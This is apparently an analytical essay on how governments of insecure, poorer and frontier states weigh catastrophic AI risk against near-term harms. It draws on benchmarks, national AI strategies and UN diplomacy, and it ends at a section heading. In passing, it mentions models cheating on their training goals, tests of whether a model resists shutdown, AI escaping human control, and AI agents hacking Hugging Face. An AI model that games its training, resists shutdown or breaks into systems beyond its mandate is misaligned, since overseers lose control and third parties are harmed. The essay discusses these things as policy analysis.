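Ireri and colleagues also object to how AI companies measure disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion is about 6% of the United Kingdom's yearly output but 150% of Kenya's. Ireri and colleagues instead propose a threshold of 5% of a country's national output, which is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. Under the companies' financial thresholds, an AI failure that bankrupted a small state would not count as a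 catastrophe. Some of the disagreement between governments may therefore be about how to measure harm.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for one kind of safeguard, the filters that check an AI model's replies for harm. Experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, had written questions meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used AI models to turn these questions into local safety rules and into conversations that obeyed or broke them. They then used Google Translate to put both into ten African languages and tested 15 models on identifying the conversations that broke the rules.

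The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses violations or flags harmless replies. OpenAI's larger safety filter scored 95 in English, 81 when only the conversations were in an African language, and 52 when the rules were in one as well. DeepSeek-3.1, the strongest model in African languages, fell from 98 to 81. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations, but some of the fall may still come from clumsy machine translation of the rules. The benchmark also covers misinformation, hate speech and bad advice, so its results cannot be used to tell whether tests for catastrophic abilities transfer equally badly.

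The UN's scientific panel has pointed to similar errors, including translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, frontier safety tests rarely catch such errors because the tests seldom include the languages concerned.

Ireri and colleagues reach a different conclusion about loss of control. They argue that a model that learns to cheat on its training goal will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London", and that African conditions may only expose the flaw sooner. Poor transfer is therefore a reason for a government to distrust a foreign safety certificate, but not to rank loss of control low. Even a government that ranked loss of control high would lack the leverage to fix the flaw, because it comes from training done abroad.

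### Whether calm countries sound like insecure ones

On the builder view, then, Norway and Barbados should sound much like Somalia, and neither should often raise loss of control unprompted.

Norway does not fit this view. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In September 2026, its prime minister joined Finland's leaders in an international appeal for control of frontier AI.

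Defenders of the builder view can reply that Norway and Finland are rich and well staffed. Both can hire specialists without having a frontier company, and their patients can see a doctor without AI. As allies of the United States, they also have less reason to distrust American rules. Lack of leverage is the only one of the four reasons that applies fully to them, and a state without leverage would try a joint appeal. But this reply weakens the builder view, because it relies on money and staff making up for the absence of an AI industry. The crowding-out view also holds that countries with enough money and staff will attend to catastrophic risks.

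Wealth also can't explain every signature. Kenya, South Africa and Moldova signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) too. Access to specialists could account for the first two, since Kenya has a safety institute and South Africa has a research hub on AI safety at the University of Cape Town, but it is harder to explain Moldova's signature that way. But signing required little of a country, and the appeal included a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, which removed one of the main reasons for a poorer country to refuse.

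Barbados would be a better test than Norway. The World Bank classes it as a high-income country, but with fewer than 300,000 people it cannot staff a large AI institute. If its government raises the risk of losing control of AI without prompting from richer partners, neither the lack of an industry nor the lack of specialists is much of a barrier to raising it.

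## The view that insecure countries have more to fear from catastrophic AI risk

A small state such as Barbados might raise concerns about an AI catastrophe simply because it would find recovery harder than a large state would. The exposure view extends this reasoning to countries facing war, poverty or weak institutions. Its defenders are mostly trying to persuade governments that they think give the danger too little attention, so their arguments are not evidence that insecure governments already rank catastrophe high.

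### Why the same disaster does more damage in a weaker state

Ireri and colleagues divide risk into hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do harm) and exposure (the contact between the two). Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955 and varied little between regions. It helped to eliminate the disease in many places but failed in Africa, where weak health services still had to treat the sick while money went to eradication.

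Ebola followed a similar pattern, killing more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone between 2014 and 2016, while hospitals in the United States treated 11 patients and lost two. An engineered pathogen might also kill the most people where hospitals are weakest. But insecurity does not determine how many people die. Nigeria was fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram in 2014, yet it stopped its Ebola outbreak after 20 cases, partly because staff from its polio programme traced the patients' contacts. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States best prepared for an epidemic, but Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans.

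Countries differ more clearly in their ability to pay for a disaster. A $200 billion disaster would cost 20 times Kenya's foreign reserves of $10 billion, according to Ireri and colleagues. The United Kingdom has reserves of $175 billion and could borrow the rest. Relative to the size of each economy, the loss would be about 25 times as large for Kenya as for the United Kingdom.

With the invented discount rates used earlier, a stable government gives a harm 20 years away 17 times the weight that a precarious one does. A harm 25 times as large for the precarious government would therefore still matter more to it. But the factor of 25 assumes that the disaster costs both countries the same number of dollars, whereas a worldwide epidemic would cost the United Kingdom far more dollars than Kenya. If it took 12% of Kenya's output and 6% of the United Kingdom's, the factor would be two. That is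 enough to outweigh discounting when the harm is three years away, but not when it is ten years away.

Weak states can also be less exposed, because a country with few computers in its ministries and power stations gives hackers little to attack. Costa Rica, a peaceful middle-income democracy, had much more to lose in 2022, when ransomware hit more than 20 government agencies. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost about 2.4% of yearly output, according to Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. The countries with most to fear from AI-assisted hacking may therefore be those that have put their services online without hiring people to defend them.

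### Six dangers for poorer countries

Abungu and co-authors (2024) make the fullest case that insecure countries have more to fear from catastrophic AI risk. They describe six dangers from highly capable AI, most of which would be made worse by a weakness that many countries in the global South share. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

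| Danger | Weakness it would act on | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher economic conditions | Growth that relies on exporting the products of cheap labour | Foreign companies automate work they used to send abroad |
| Deadlier armed conflict | Recurring wars | More groups obtain autonomous weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Weak courts, regulators and civil society | AI agents watch, censor and threaten opponents around the clock |
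| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | AI that knows its users and sounds like a friend changes their beliefs |
| Cultural subordination | Cultures that Western ones already overshadow | Everyone adopts systems trained mainly on Western data and judgements |
| Mass death from misaligned AI | None in particular | A system pursues goals that conflict with human survival |

The last danger is the most catastrophic, but it has the least to do with insecurity. Abungu and co-authors argue that mass deaths in the global South would be "particularly unjust", because richer countries build the technology and take most of the benefits. That is a moral reason to care about misaligned AI, but it does not show that the danger is greater in Nairobi than in London.

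The risk of lasting dictatorship is different because the government ranking the risks may be the source of this one. Abungu and co-authors note that an autocrat might prefer AI to soldiers because it is less likely to disobey out of conscience or to overthrow him. Using it would make him feel safer while putting citizens in more danger. An unelected ruler who fears a coup therefore has little reason to rank this risk high on a national list, however real it is for everyone else.

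### How lost jobs could become a national disaster

Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres and software services. Abungu and co-authors expect AI to take over the office work first, then simple manual work once engineers build it into robots. Companies in rich countries would then move the work back to their own countries. Poorer countries would lose export income, while the productivity gains would go to countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers.

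The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call-centre industries, offers a partial test of whether automation reduces employment. *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay by Singh and Vale for the AI Now Institute in New York, cites a news report that bots were in use less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and almost 25% by 2021. Yet by the industry's own count, its workforce grew from about 1.3 million in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024. That growth may not last, because AI agents are much more capable now than they were in 2024.

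Whether such losses amount to a catastrophe depends on their size and speed. The industry earned about $38 billion in 2024, roughly 8% of the country's output. It would have to lose about three-fifths of those earnings to reach Ireri and colleagues' threshold for severe harm, 5% of national output. Losing that much in one year could start a currency crisis. Losing it over ten years would take about half a percentage point off growth each year, which would be painful but manageable in an economy growing at 5%.

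A finance minister who accepts this argument has good reason to fear highly capable AI, but also a strong reason to adopt it quickly so that local companies keep their customers. The economic danger may therefore lead a government to demand access to AI, as the builder view predicts.

### How AI could make civil wars deadlier

Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and co-authors argue that AI would make such wars more frequent and more destructive, partly by spreading autonomous weapons. Militias can get weapons from patrons even if, as sceptics say, they lack the computing power and engineers to build them. Observers have accused Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of supplying drones and other arms to the sides in Sudan's war. Fighters can also adapt commercial drones or buy smuggled ones, and prices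 tend to fall.

Such weapons make it easier for a group to attack, because it loses fewer fighters, its unskilled recruits can aim accurately, and its victims may not know whom to blame. Automated systems on both sides could also mistake an accident for an attack and exchange fire before a commander intervened. In the most extreme case, a group makes a biological weapon with step-by-step guidance from an AI model.

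The spread of weapons is the best-supported step. It is harder to show how many deaths AI would add, because attackers in these wars already kill on a large scale without it. Ireri and colleagues list several cases, including Ethiopia's Tigray war, where attackers killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum in about 24 hours in November 2020. In another, Boko Haram killed an estimated 150 to 2,000 people in five days in the Nigerian town of Baga. Ireri and colleagues count a harm as a severe AI risk only if it would not have happened without AI. An engineered epidemic started by a group with no biologists would count, but killings by a drone that replaces a rifle may not.

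Incitement lies somewhere in between. Ireri and colleagues point out that AI-written propaganda can spread by radio, text message and word of mouth to people who have never been online, in places where few can check it. Militias have spread hatred by radio before, most notoriously in Rwanda in 1994, but AI would let a small group do it in many languages at once.

### What countries without frontier developers can do

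Abungu and co-authors accept much of the argument from lack of leverage. A government that banned a dangerous AI service could not stop people from reaching it through a virtual private network, and the data centres would usually be outside its jurisdiction. They recommend that governments act while the systems are still in development, by appointing experts to study highly capable AI in particular, covering it in national policy, and forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments.

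Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan had listed more specific means of influence a year earlier in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* Some countries outside the frontier states host large computers. In 2023 India had a supercomputer that ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced data centres there with more than a gigawatt of capacity. A host government could inspect the buildings and make developers report large training runs and pause if a model showed dangerous abilities. It could also require risk assessments from local companies that adapt powerful open models, and set conditions for the workers whose ratings of AI answers help developers train models to refuse harmful requests.

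These levers work best for India and Singapore, the paper's main examples, and hardly at all for Somalia or Yemen. They are also easy to lose, because a company facing strict rules on data centres or rating work can move to another country, and developers already use AI to do some of the rating.

The remaining way to exert influence, through treaties, is open to any state with a vote, and developing countries have used it successfully. In 2001, during South Africa's AIDS epidemic, the African Group at the World Trade Organization asked for a special session on patents and medicines. That November the organisation's members declared that patent rules should support public health, which made it easier for poor countries to obtain cheap generic drugs. However, that campaign sought access to a technology, which is nearly the opposite of what a campaign to restrain frontier AI would ask for.

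### Whether safety helps development

Wiaterek and colleagues try to resolve that conflict by arguing that safety makes development last. They cite as a warning the Bataan nuclear power station in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety standards into the training and equipment it helps poorer countries obtain. They also cite M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, and credit its rapid growth to the trust that came from strong institutional backing and security.

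Both examples are more complicated than they seem. The Bataan nuclear plant is near a volcano, but the Philippine government abandoned it in 1986 after Ferdinand Marcos fell from power, amid accusations of corruption and alarm over Chernobyl. Better safety planning alone might not have saved it. M-PESA began in 2007, before Kenya had detailed rules for mobile money, although its operator kept customers' deposits in a trust at commercial banks. Its history is better evidence for a few firm safeguards than for extensive regulation.

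The examples also concern harm that customers or neighbours would notice. A Kenyan clinic benefits if its AI tool gives reliable advice, but it gains much less from a test of whether a frontier model would resist shutdown. The development argument supports work on catastrophic risk most strongly in cybersecurity, because specialists who protect a bank from fraud can also help protect the power grid.

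### Whether present harms already count as existential

Writers on AI usually reserve "existential" for a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Singh and Vale object that this definition considers only the hazard, when a society's vulnerability and exposure also affect whether an event destroys it. A shock that a rich country survives may therefore be existential for a poorer one. They conclude that AI already threatens people in the global South with harm as large and as morally serious as the disasters predicted from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

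Singh and Vale's examples are autonomous weapons, lost offshore jobs, and pollution from mining and electronic waste. They cite a UN expert panel's 2021 report that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with weapons able to find their own targets. The panel did not establish that these weapons killed anyone. Much of the essay's other evidence on weapons concerns human-piloted drones, and AI accounts for only part of the world's mining and electronic waste. Singh and Vale make a better case for their definition than for the claim that present AI harms already meet it.

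The definition still affects how outsiders should interpret what governments say. A minister who calls autonomous weapons an existential threat to the country may mean damage to a whole society, even though the weapons already exist. If so, counting the statement as concern about near-term harm would understate it.

Singh and Vale agree with Abungu and co-authors that vulnerability determines how much damage a hazard does, and both name autonomous weapons and lost export work as dangers. They disagree about which AI systems deserve attention. Singh and Vale argue that talk of distant apocalypse draws attention away from real suffering. Abungu and co-authors reply, in effect, that general concern about AI is not enough, because future systems will be more dangerous than present ones. Speed is another point of disagreement. Ireri and colleagues exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as a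 thousand deaths over a decade, because governments would need different methods to deal with it.

Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that AI's slow harms deserve attention. Her examples include credit scores that shut informal workers out of borrowing and automated welfare systems that allow no appeal. She calls these harms "slow violence" and also accepts that fears about biological attacks and loss of control are legitimate.

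Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, argues that governments can address both existential and near-term risks. The United States can do this by funding separate teams, but it is harder for a ministry whose only AI specialist must choose which meeting to attend. People who prioritize either kind of risk could still support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which pose both.

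### When exposed states put catastrophe first

Small island states put a distant catastrophe first, and they had no large industry causing it. In April 1987 high waves flooded Malé, the capital of the Maldives, and that October the country's president warned the UN General Assembly that rising seas could destroy it. Small states met in Malé in 1989 and formed the Alliance of Small Island States the next year. In 1994 the alliance proposed that rich countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, before governments agreed to the weaker Kyoto Protocol. It later campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C, a goal included in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

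Several of these states, such as Kiribati and Tuvalu, have appeared on the World Bank's list of fragile countries because of weak institutions, yet they ranked a distant danger first. Their delegations were tiny, and lawyers based in London helped them draft proposals to address the danger.

The second case is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017 while the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen voted in favour during wars on their own territory. But most of the six states that led the effort to open negotiations (Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa) were at peace. South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, took no part because it relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. A military threat can make a government want a dangerous technology on its side, even if its country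 would suffer badly from that technology's use.

### Whether AI looks as dangerous

People in the Maldives could see the water, and scientists could measure how fast it was rising. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki told diplomats what nuclear bombs had done, as did people from the Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958. Researchers also estimated that a regional nuclear war between India and Pakistan could disrupt the climate and put two billion people at risk of famine, which made the danger real to countries far from either side.

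Ashby compares AI with nuclear weapons because a few actors' decisions could affect the whole world. But there has been no AI catastrophe whose survivors could describe it to diplomats. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusion into Australian health statistics in 2026 were real failures of control, but they killed nobody. Scientists also can't measure loss of control the way they measure sea level. The UN's scientific panel may supply some of the missing evidence, and is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

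AI also differs in what poorer countries would have to give up. The islands produced less than 1% of the world's emissions, and the states that signed the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to surrender, so restraint required little of them. Many insecure governments see AI more as India sees climate change. Floods and heat threaten India, but it relied on coal to escape poverty. At the Paris talks in 2015, its prime minister insisted that developing countries needed room to grow and rich countries should make the deepest cuts. A government that expects AI to bring medical care, teaching and exports has a similar reason to ask others to accept limits first.

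There is little sign so far that insecure governments have drawn the conclusion Abungu and co-authors want. A study cited in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) found that only 26.8% of the states it measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister, whose country had declared an emergency over a cyberattack four years earlier, complained that the places with the most AI infrastructure also hold most of the evidence about AI's risks. Both wanted a say in what counts as safe, but neither complaint shows which AI risk their government fears most.

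## Whether insecurity shows up in national AI strategies

National AI strategies are better evidence of a government's priorities than a delegate's complaint in Geneva. If the crowding-out view is right, strategies from countries at war should give less space to safety, especially catastrophic risk, than strategies from countries at peace with similar incomes.

### What African governments have written

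The closest evidence is the study of African governments by Iluobe and Selvan, who also graded how far each strategy specified institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted ten governments and the African Union by attitude too, using about three speeches or statements for each. "Development champions", such as Ethiopia and Uganda, talked almost entirely about growth. "Governance advocates", such as Kenya and Morocco, gave more weight to regulation and ethics. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda fell in between.

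The national AI strategies all put development first. Nigeria's government ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda's wants to make the country a continental AI hub, and Senegal's treats AI as part of its general development plan. The strategies give safety uneven attention, nearly all of it to near-term harms: disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Kenya's goes a little further by listing the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from local data. Iluobe and Selvan found little in the strategies on the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy or the risks of increasingly capable frontier AI.

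Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce money explains part of this, as the luxury argument holds, but add a more practical reason. Faked videos and data breaches have identifiable victims, and regulators already have laws that cover them. A minister who worries about the concentration of AI power has no obvious rule to write and no regulator to refer the problem to. Iluobe and Selvan also suspect that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

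Their essay has two inconsistencies that matter to anyone reusing its ratings. The introduction mentions strategies from twelve countries, but the method section and the table cover thirteen. The text also groups Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that care mainly about adoption, although the table puts Ethiopia's strategy two grades above theirs on safety. Ethiopia's public statements scored low, which may explain the mismatch.

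### Safety ratings and conflict

The table sets Iluobe and Selvan's safety ratings beside each country's place in Vision of Humanity's *2026 Global Peace Index* (2026), which ranks 163 countries from most to least peaceful. Iluobe and Selvan did not make this comparison and drew no conclusions about conflict. The table lists the least peaceful country first.

| Country | Safety in strategy | Safety in public statements | Peace rank (of 163) |
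|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | High | Medium | 142 |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | 138 |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | 132 |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | 123 |
| Benin | Low | Not covered | 122 |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | 114 |
| Egypt | Low | Not covered | 113 |
| Mauritania | Low | Not covered | 112 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | 93 |
| Zambia | Low | Low | 82 |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | 76 |
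| Senegal | Low | Not covered | 75 |
| Morocco | High | High | 65 |

The index also counts crime and military spending, so a low-ranked country is not always at war. South Africa's low rank is due more to violent crime than to armed conflict. The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, which covers the year to June 2026, is a stricter test. It lists only two of the thirteen countries, Nigeria and Ethiopia, as conflict states. *Conflict Trends* (2026), by Siri Aas Rustad of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, counted 34 conflicts in Africa in 2025 that involved no government, 14 of them in Nigeria. Nigeria also had 11,968 conflict deaths that year, according to data from the conflict monitor ACLED cited in The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria’s 2025 conflict deaths surpass Middle East war zones*.

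These two countries' strategies score high and medium-high on safety, while those of Zambia and Senegal, which are much more peaceful, score low. The six low-scoring countries average a peace rank of about 100, and the other seven average 113. If anything, the more violent countries wrote more about safety, which is the opposite of what the crowding-out view predicts.

Thirteen countries are too few to settle the question either way, though. The rank correlation between violence and the safety rating is 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few countries, it would have to reach about 0.56 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Leaving out Morocco alone raises it to 0.61, so the result depends heavily on one country.

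The thirteen strategies were also not written independently. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that African national strategies stay closer to the African Union's strategy than European ones do to the European Union's. They suggest that governments short of specialists use the continental text as a template. Where that happened, a safety passage may be borrowed and so tell us little about what a ministry's own officials fear.

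The ratings for public statements fit the crowding-out view better. Four countries score lower in their statements than in their strategies, Nigeria and Ethiopia by two grades and Ghana and Rwanda by one. Specialists and foreign advisers can write a careful strategy while a war continues, but a president's speech reflects what occupies the president. Limited attention at the top would therefore lower the ratings for statements more than those for strategies. However, this evidence comes from only two countries and a handful of speeches.

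Neither set of ratings shows how a government ranks catastrophic risk, because the safety score combines every kind of risk.

### Which insecure states have a strategy at all

Faveri and Bhasin searched for AI strategies from 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. Matching their list to the World Bank's conflict list gives a much lower rate for insecure states. Of the 21 places on the World Bank's list, only Ethiopia, Lebanon, Nigeria, Ukraine and the Palestinian territories had a strategy, and the Palestinian one was not publicly accessible. Four more were drafting one, and Somalia's government had called for one. The other 11, including DR Congo, Yemen and Sudan, had nothing.

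The World Bank lists another 17 countries as fragile because of weak institutions, without classing them as conflict states. None had published an AI strategy, and only Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe were preparing one. War seems to be less of an obstacle to having a strategy than weak institutions are. Size explains part of the difference, since the fragile group includes tiny countries such as Kiribati and Tuvalu. Monaco and Liechtenstein, which are also tiny but rich and peaceful, have no strategy either. The difference still fits the idea that insecurity acts mainly through a shortage of staff.

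A comparison of national strategies covers only the better-organised insecure states. Iluobe and Selvan make a similar point about their sample, which consists of Africa's most engaged governments. If even these say little about long-term risk, other African governments probably say less. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, so the gap in coverage may be narrowing.

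### What individual strategies contain

Catastrophic risk is rarely a theme in national AI strategies of any kind. Faveri and Bhasin coded the 74 strategies that were available in English. They found support for research in 71, ethical use in 68, and the ambition to become an AI leader in 59. Only 23 included human rights among their goals, and only 15 included national security or law and order. Faveri and Bhasin drew their categories from themes they found in the documents, and none covers loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. The nearest are general ones such as "ensure safety and security". Some strategies may still mention catastrophe in passing.

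Timing explains much of this omission. Governments published 51 of the 74 strategies in 2022 or earlier, when few officials anywhere had heard of frontier AI. Faveri and Bhasin also note that governments often put security plans in separate documents, as in Canada, whose defence industrial strategy refers to AI throughout.

Nigeria's government published a draft strategy in August 2024 that covers inclusive growth, better public services, start-ups and responsible handling of data. Iluobe and Selvan single it out for its formal framework for assessing and categorising risks, which few other African strategies have. Those risks are overwhelmingly near-term. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, doubt that the government could enforce much of the strategy, because regulators are weak, electricity is short and only 41% of Nigerians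 use the internet.

Pakistan's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Policy on 30 July 2025, less than three months after four days of fighting with India. The policy is mostly about jobs and investment and does not reflect the recent conflict. It sets targets to train a million people by 2030 and to produce 1,000 local AI products within five years. One of its six pillars, on a secure AI ecosystem, covers data protection, cybersecurity and human oversight of ordinary systems, but the policy sets out no measures against loss of control over AI.

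Ukraine's main national AI text is the *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which the cabinet adopted in December 2020. Russian-backed forces had held part of the Donbas since 2014, but the full-scale invasion was 14 months away. The priority fields include defence, cybersecurity and information security alongside education, science and the economy. This is unusual, since 59 strategies have no security goal. In 2024 the digital ministry added a white paper on regulation, which proposed voluntary tools for companies first and a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act later. The white paper addresses human rights and product safety in large part because Ukraine has applied to join the EU. Neither document makes loss of control a priority.

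Zambia and Norway are both peaceful countries with no frontier developer. Faveri and Bhasin single out Zambia's 2024 strategy for its emphasis on inclusion and fair distribution of benefits, but Iluobe and Selvan found little in it on safety. Norway's strategy dates from January 2020 and covers only civilian uses. It adopts seven principles for trustworthy AI from a European expert group, including respect for human autonomy and control. That principle applies to everyday systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and was not written with frontier AI in mind. Six years later Norway's government chose frontier AI safety as its main theme for Nordic-Baltic cooperation, so the 2020 strategy does not show how it ranks AI risks now.

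**The United States.** *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, is mainly about deregulation, data centres and exports. It nevertheless tells federal agencies to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, and for research into how to interpret and control AI systems. However, it recommends that officials delete references to misinformation, a near-term harm, from a federal guide to managing AI risk. *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, describes the plan as having little on ethical risks beyond national security.

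**China.** The State Council's *New Generation AI Development Plan* of 2017 sets the goals of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and keeping AI safe and controllable. An "AI Plus" plan from August 2025 sets targets for adoption across the economy. Chinese officials deal with catastrophic risk in a more technical document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later. It covers biased output, faked content, the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

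The two frontier states are thus the only ones of these seven whose official texts treat catastrophic risk as a subject for government work. That supports the builder view, with two reservations. The American plan treats the danger mostly as misuse by enemies, as a state preoccupied with military rivalry also would. And rich governments publish many specialised documents, while a poorer one may put everything it has to say about AI into a single strategy, so comparing Nigeria's one text with China's many exaggerates the difference in concern.

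### Sorting strategies by content and by capability

Two recent studies test whether national AI strategies fall into recognisable camps. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest flagship strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores were based on meaning instead of keyword counts, so two governments could receive similar scores even if they used different vocabulary.

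They built two broader measures from the scores. One is the balance between the language of ethics and regulation and the language of growth and innovation. The other is how much a text stresses practical delivery, such as public services and data infrastructure. Four clusters emerged, and none matched the usual division into American, European and Chinese models.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
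|---|---|
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, United Kingdom, Sweden, Italy, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Moldova |
| Balanced, with economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Peru |
| Light on all eight themes | Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, Cyprus, United Arab Emirates |

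The clusters do not match the predictions of the crowding-out or builder views either. Ethiopia, which has several armed conflicts, shares a cluster with Sweden. The two main frontier states fall into different clusters, and South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, is grouped with Canada. But Antoine and Chalmers did not score national security or catastrophic risk, so two governments in the same cluster could still disagree entirely about which AI disaster matters. Their result shows only that neither insecurity nor a frontier industry determines the general character of a strategy. The result also depends on the choice of document. They used the 2025 plan to place the United States, and say the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put it elsewhere on the map.

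Cai and Guan sort developing countries by what governments can do before looking at what they want. They assess infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and then read strategies, draft laws and budgets to see which way a government leans. The result is four types:

- development-first, including Nigeria, Kenya and most of the African Union
- rule-balancing, mainly South-East Asian states that rely on non-binding regional guidelines
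- sovereignty-shaping, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, which build their own computing power and promote their own rules
- external-embedding, such as Pacific and Caribbean islands, which take rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies

Cai and Guan's scheme does not consider war, and it puts Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal in the same type despite their very different security situations. They argue that a development-first government cares about risk but judges that adopting costly safety rules too early would stifle local companies. The external-embedding type also complicates any count of safety passages, because a government that copies a European template may end up with an impressive chapter on risk and nobody to apply it.

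Administrative capacity may predict Iluobe and Selvan's safety ratings better than peace does. In the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are to use AI, Kenya ranks 68th, Nigeria 70th, Rwanda 74th and Ghana 78th. All four have safety ratings of medium-high or high, while Senegal, in 96th place, has a low one. Egypt is an exception, since it ranks 52nd and has a low rating. Governments also score higher on the index for having an AI strategy, so it partly measures the same thing as the ratings.

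Cai and Guan mainly recommend more computing power, data and training for developing countries. China takes the same position in its AI diplomacy, which is relevant context for their description of safety rules as a burden.

### Separating insecurity from income and industry

Laws are better evidence than strategies because they bind the government that passes them. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, catalogues 734 AI policies, principles and programmes and finds only three comprehensive AI laws in force, in the EU, China and Peru. It notes the paradox that the places investing most in AI wrote laws to manage risk, while Peru wrote one mainly to promote growth. This could support the builder view, but Peru is also much poorer than the EU and has fewer officials, and three laws are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

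A better comparison would hold income roughly constant. Nigeria and Zambia both have a national income of a little over $1,000 per person and no frontier developer. Nigeria has far more violence, but its AI strategy has a much higher safety rating. Ethiopia and Rwanda are both among the world's poorest countries, and both strategies score medium-high although only Ethiopia is at war. Neither pair supports the crowding-out view. But Nigeria has about ten times Zambia's population, and a larger civil service can spare more people to write about AI, so the first comparison also needs a peaceful country of Nigeria's size. Indonesia comes closest, but it is several times richer.

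A researcher could isolate the effect of a frontier industry by comparing rich, peaceful countries with and without one, using documents from the same year. The United Kingdom and Norway are a natural pair. If British texts from 2025 and 2026 discuss loss of control at length and Norwegian texts hardly discuss it, that would support the builder view. If both discuss it at length, money and staff are the better explanation.

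The coding would also need to replace Iluobe and Selvan's single safety score with separate scores for near-term harm, mass-casualty misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Each should record whether the text assigns the problem to an office with a budget or merely mentions it. Two people should score every document independently, with the country's name removed, because a reader who knows that a text comes from Somalia may expect it to be about survival. Strategies from before 2023 should be left out or compared only with one another.

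Even a well-designed study would have few cases. Only four places on the World Bank's conflict list have a strategy that outsiders can read, and two of those are in Africa, where governments have borrowed from the same continental text. Comparing one country's strategies over time would help, since its size, language and legal tradition stay much the same. Finland wrote its first strategy in 2017, five years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine led it to apply to NATO. Ukraine wrote its Concept before the full-scale war. If a new Ukrainian strategy devoted less space to catastrophic risk than comparable countries' strategies from the same year, that would be the best evidence yet for crowding out. If it devoted more space to engineered pathogens or attacks on the power grid, that would suggest war had made those dangers easier to imagine.

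## What insecure and frontier states have said about AI at the United Nations

Somalia and DR Congo have no national AI strategy, but both governments talk about AI at the United Nations, where they often answer the same questions as the frontier states. The Security Council held high-level meetings on AI in September 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face between the two, so comparing the statements made at each meeting gives some idea of whether that incident changed what insecure governments say.

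### The Security Council in September 2025

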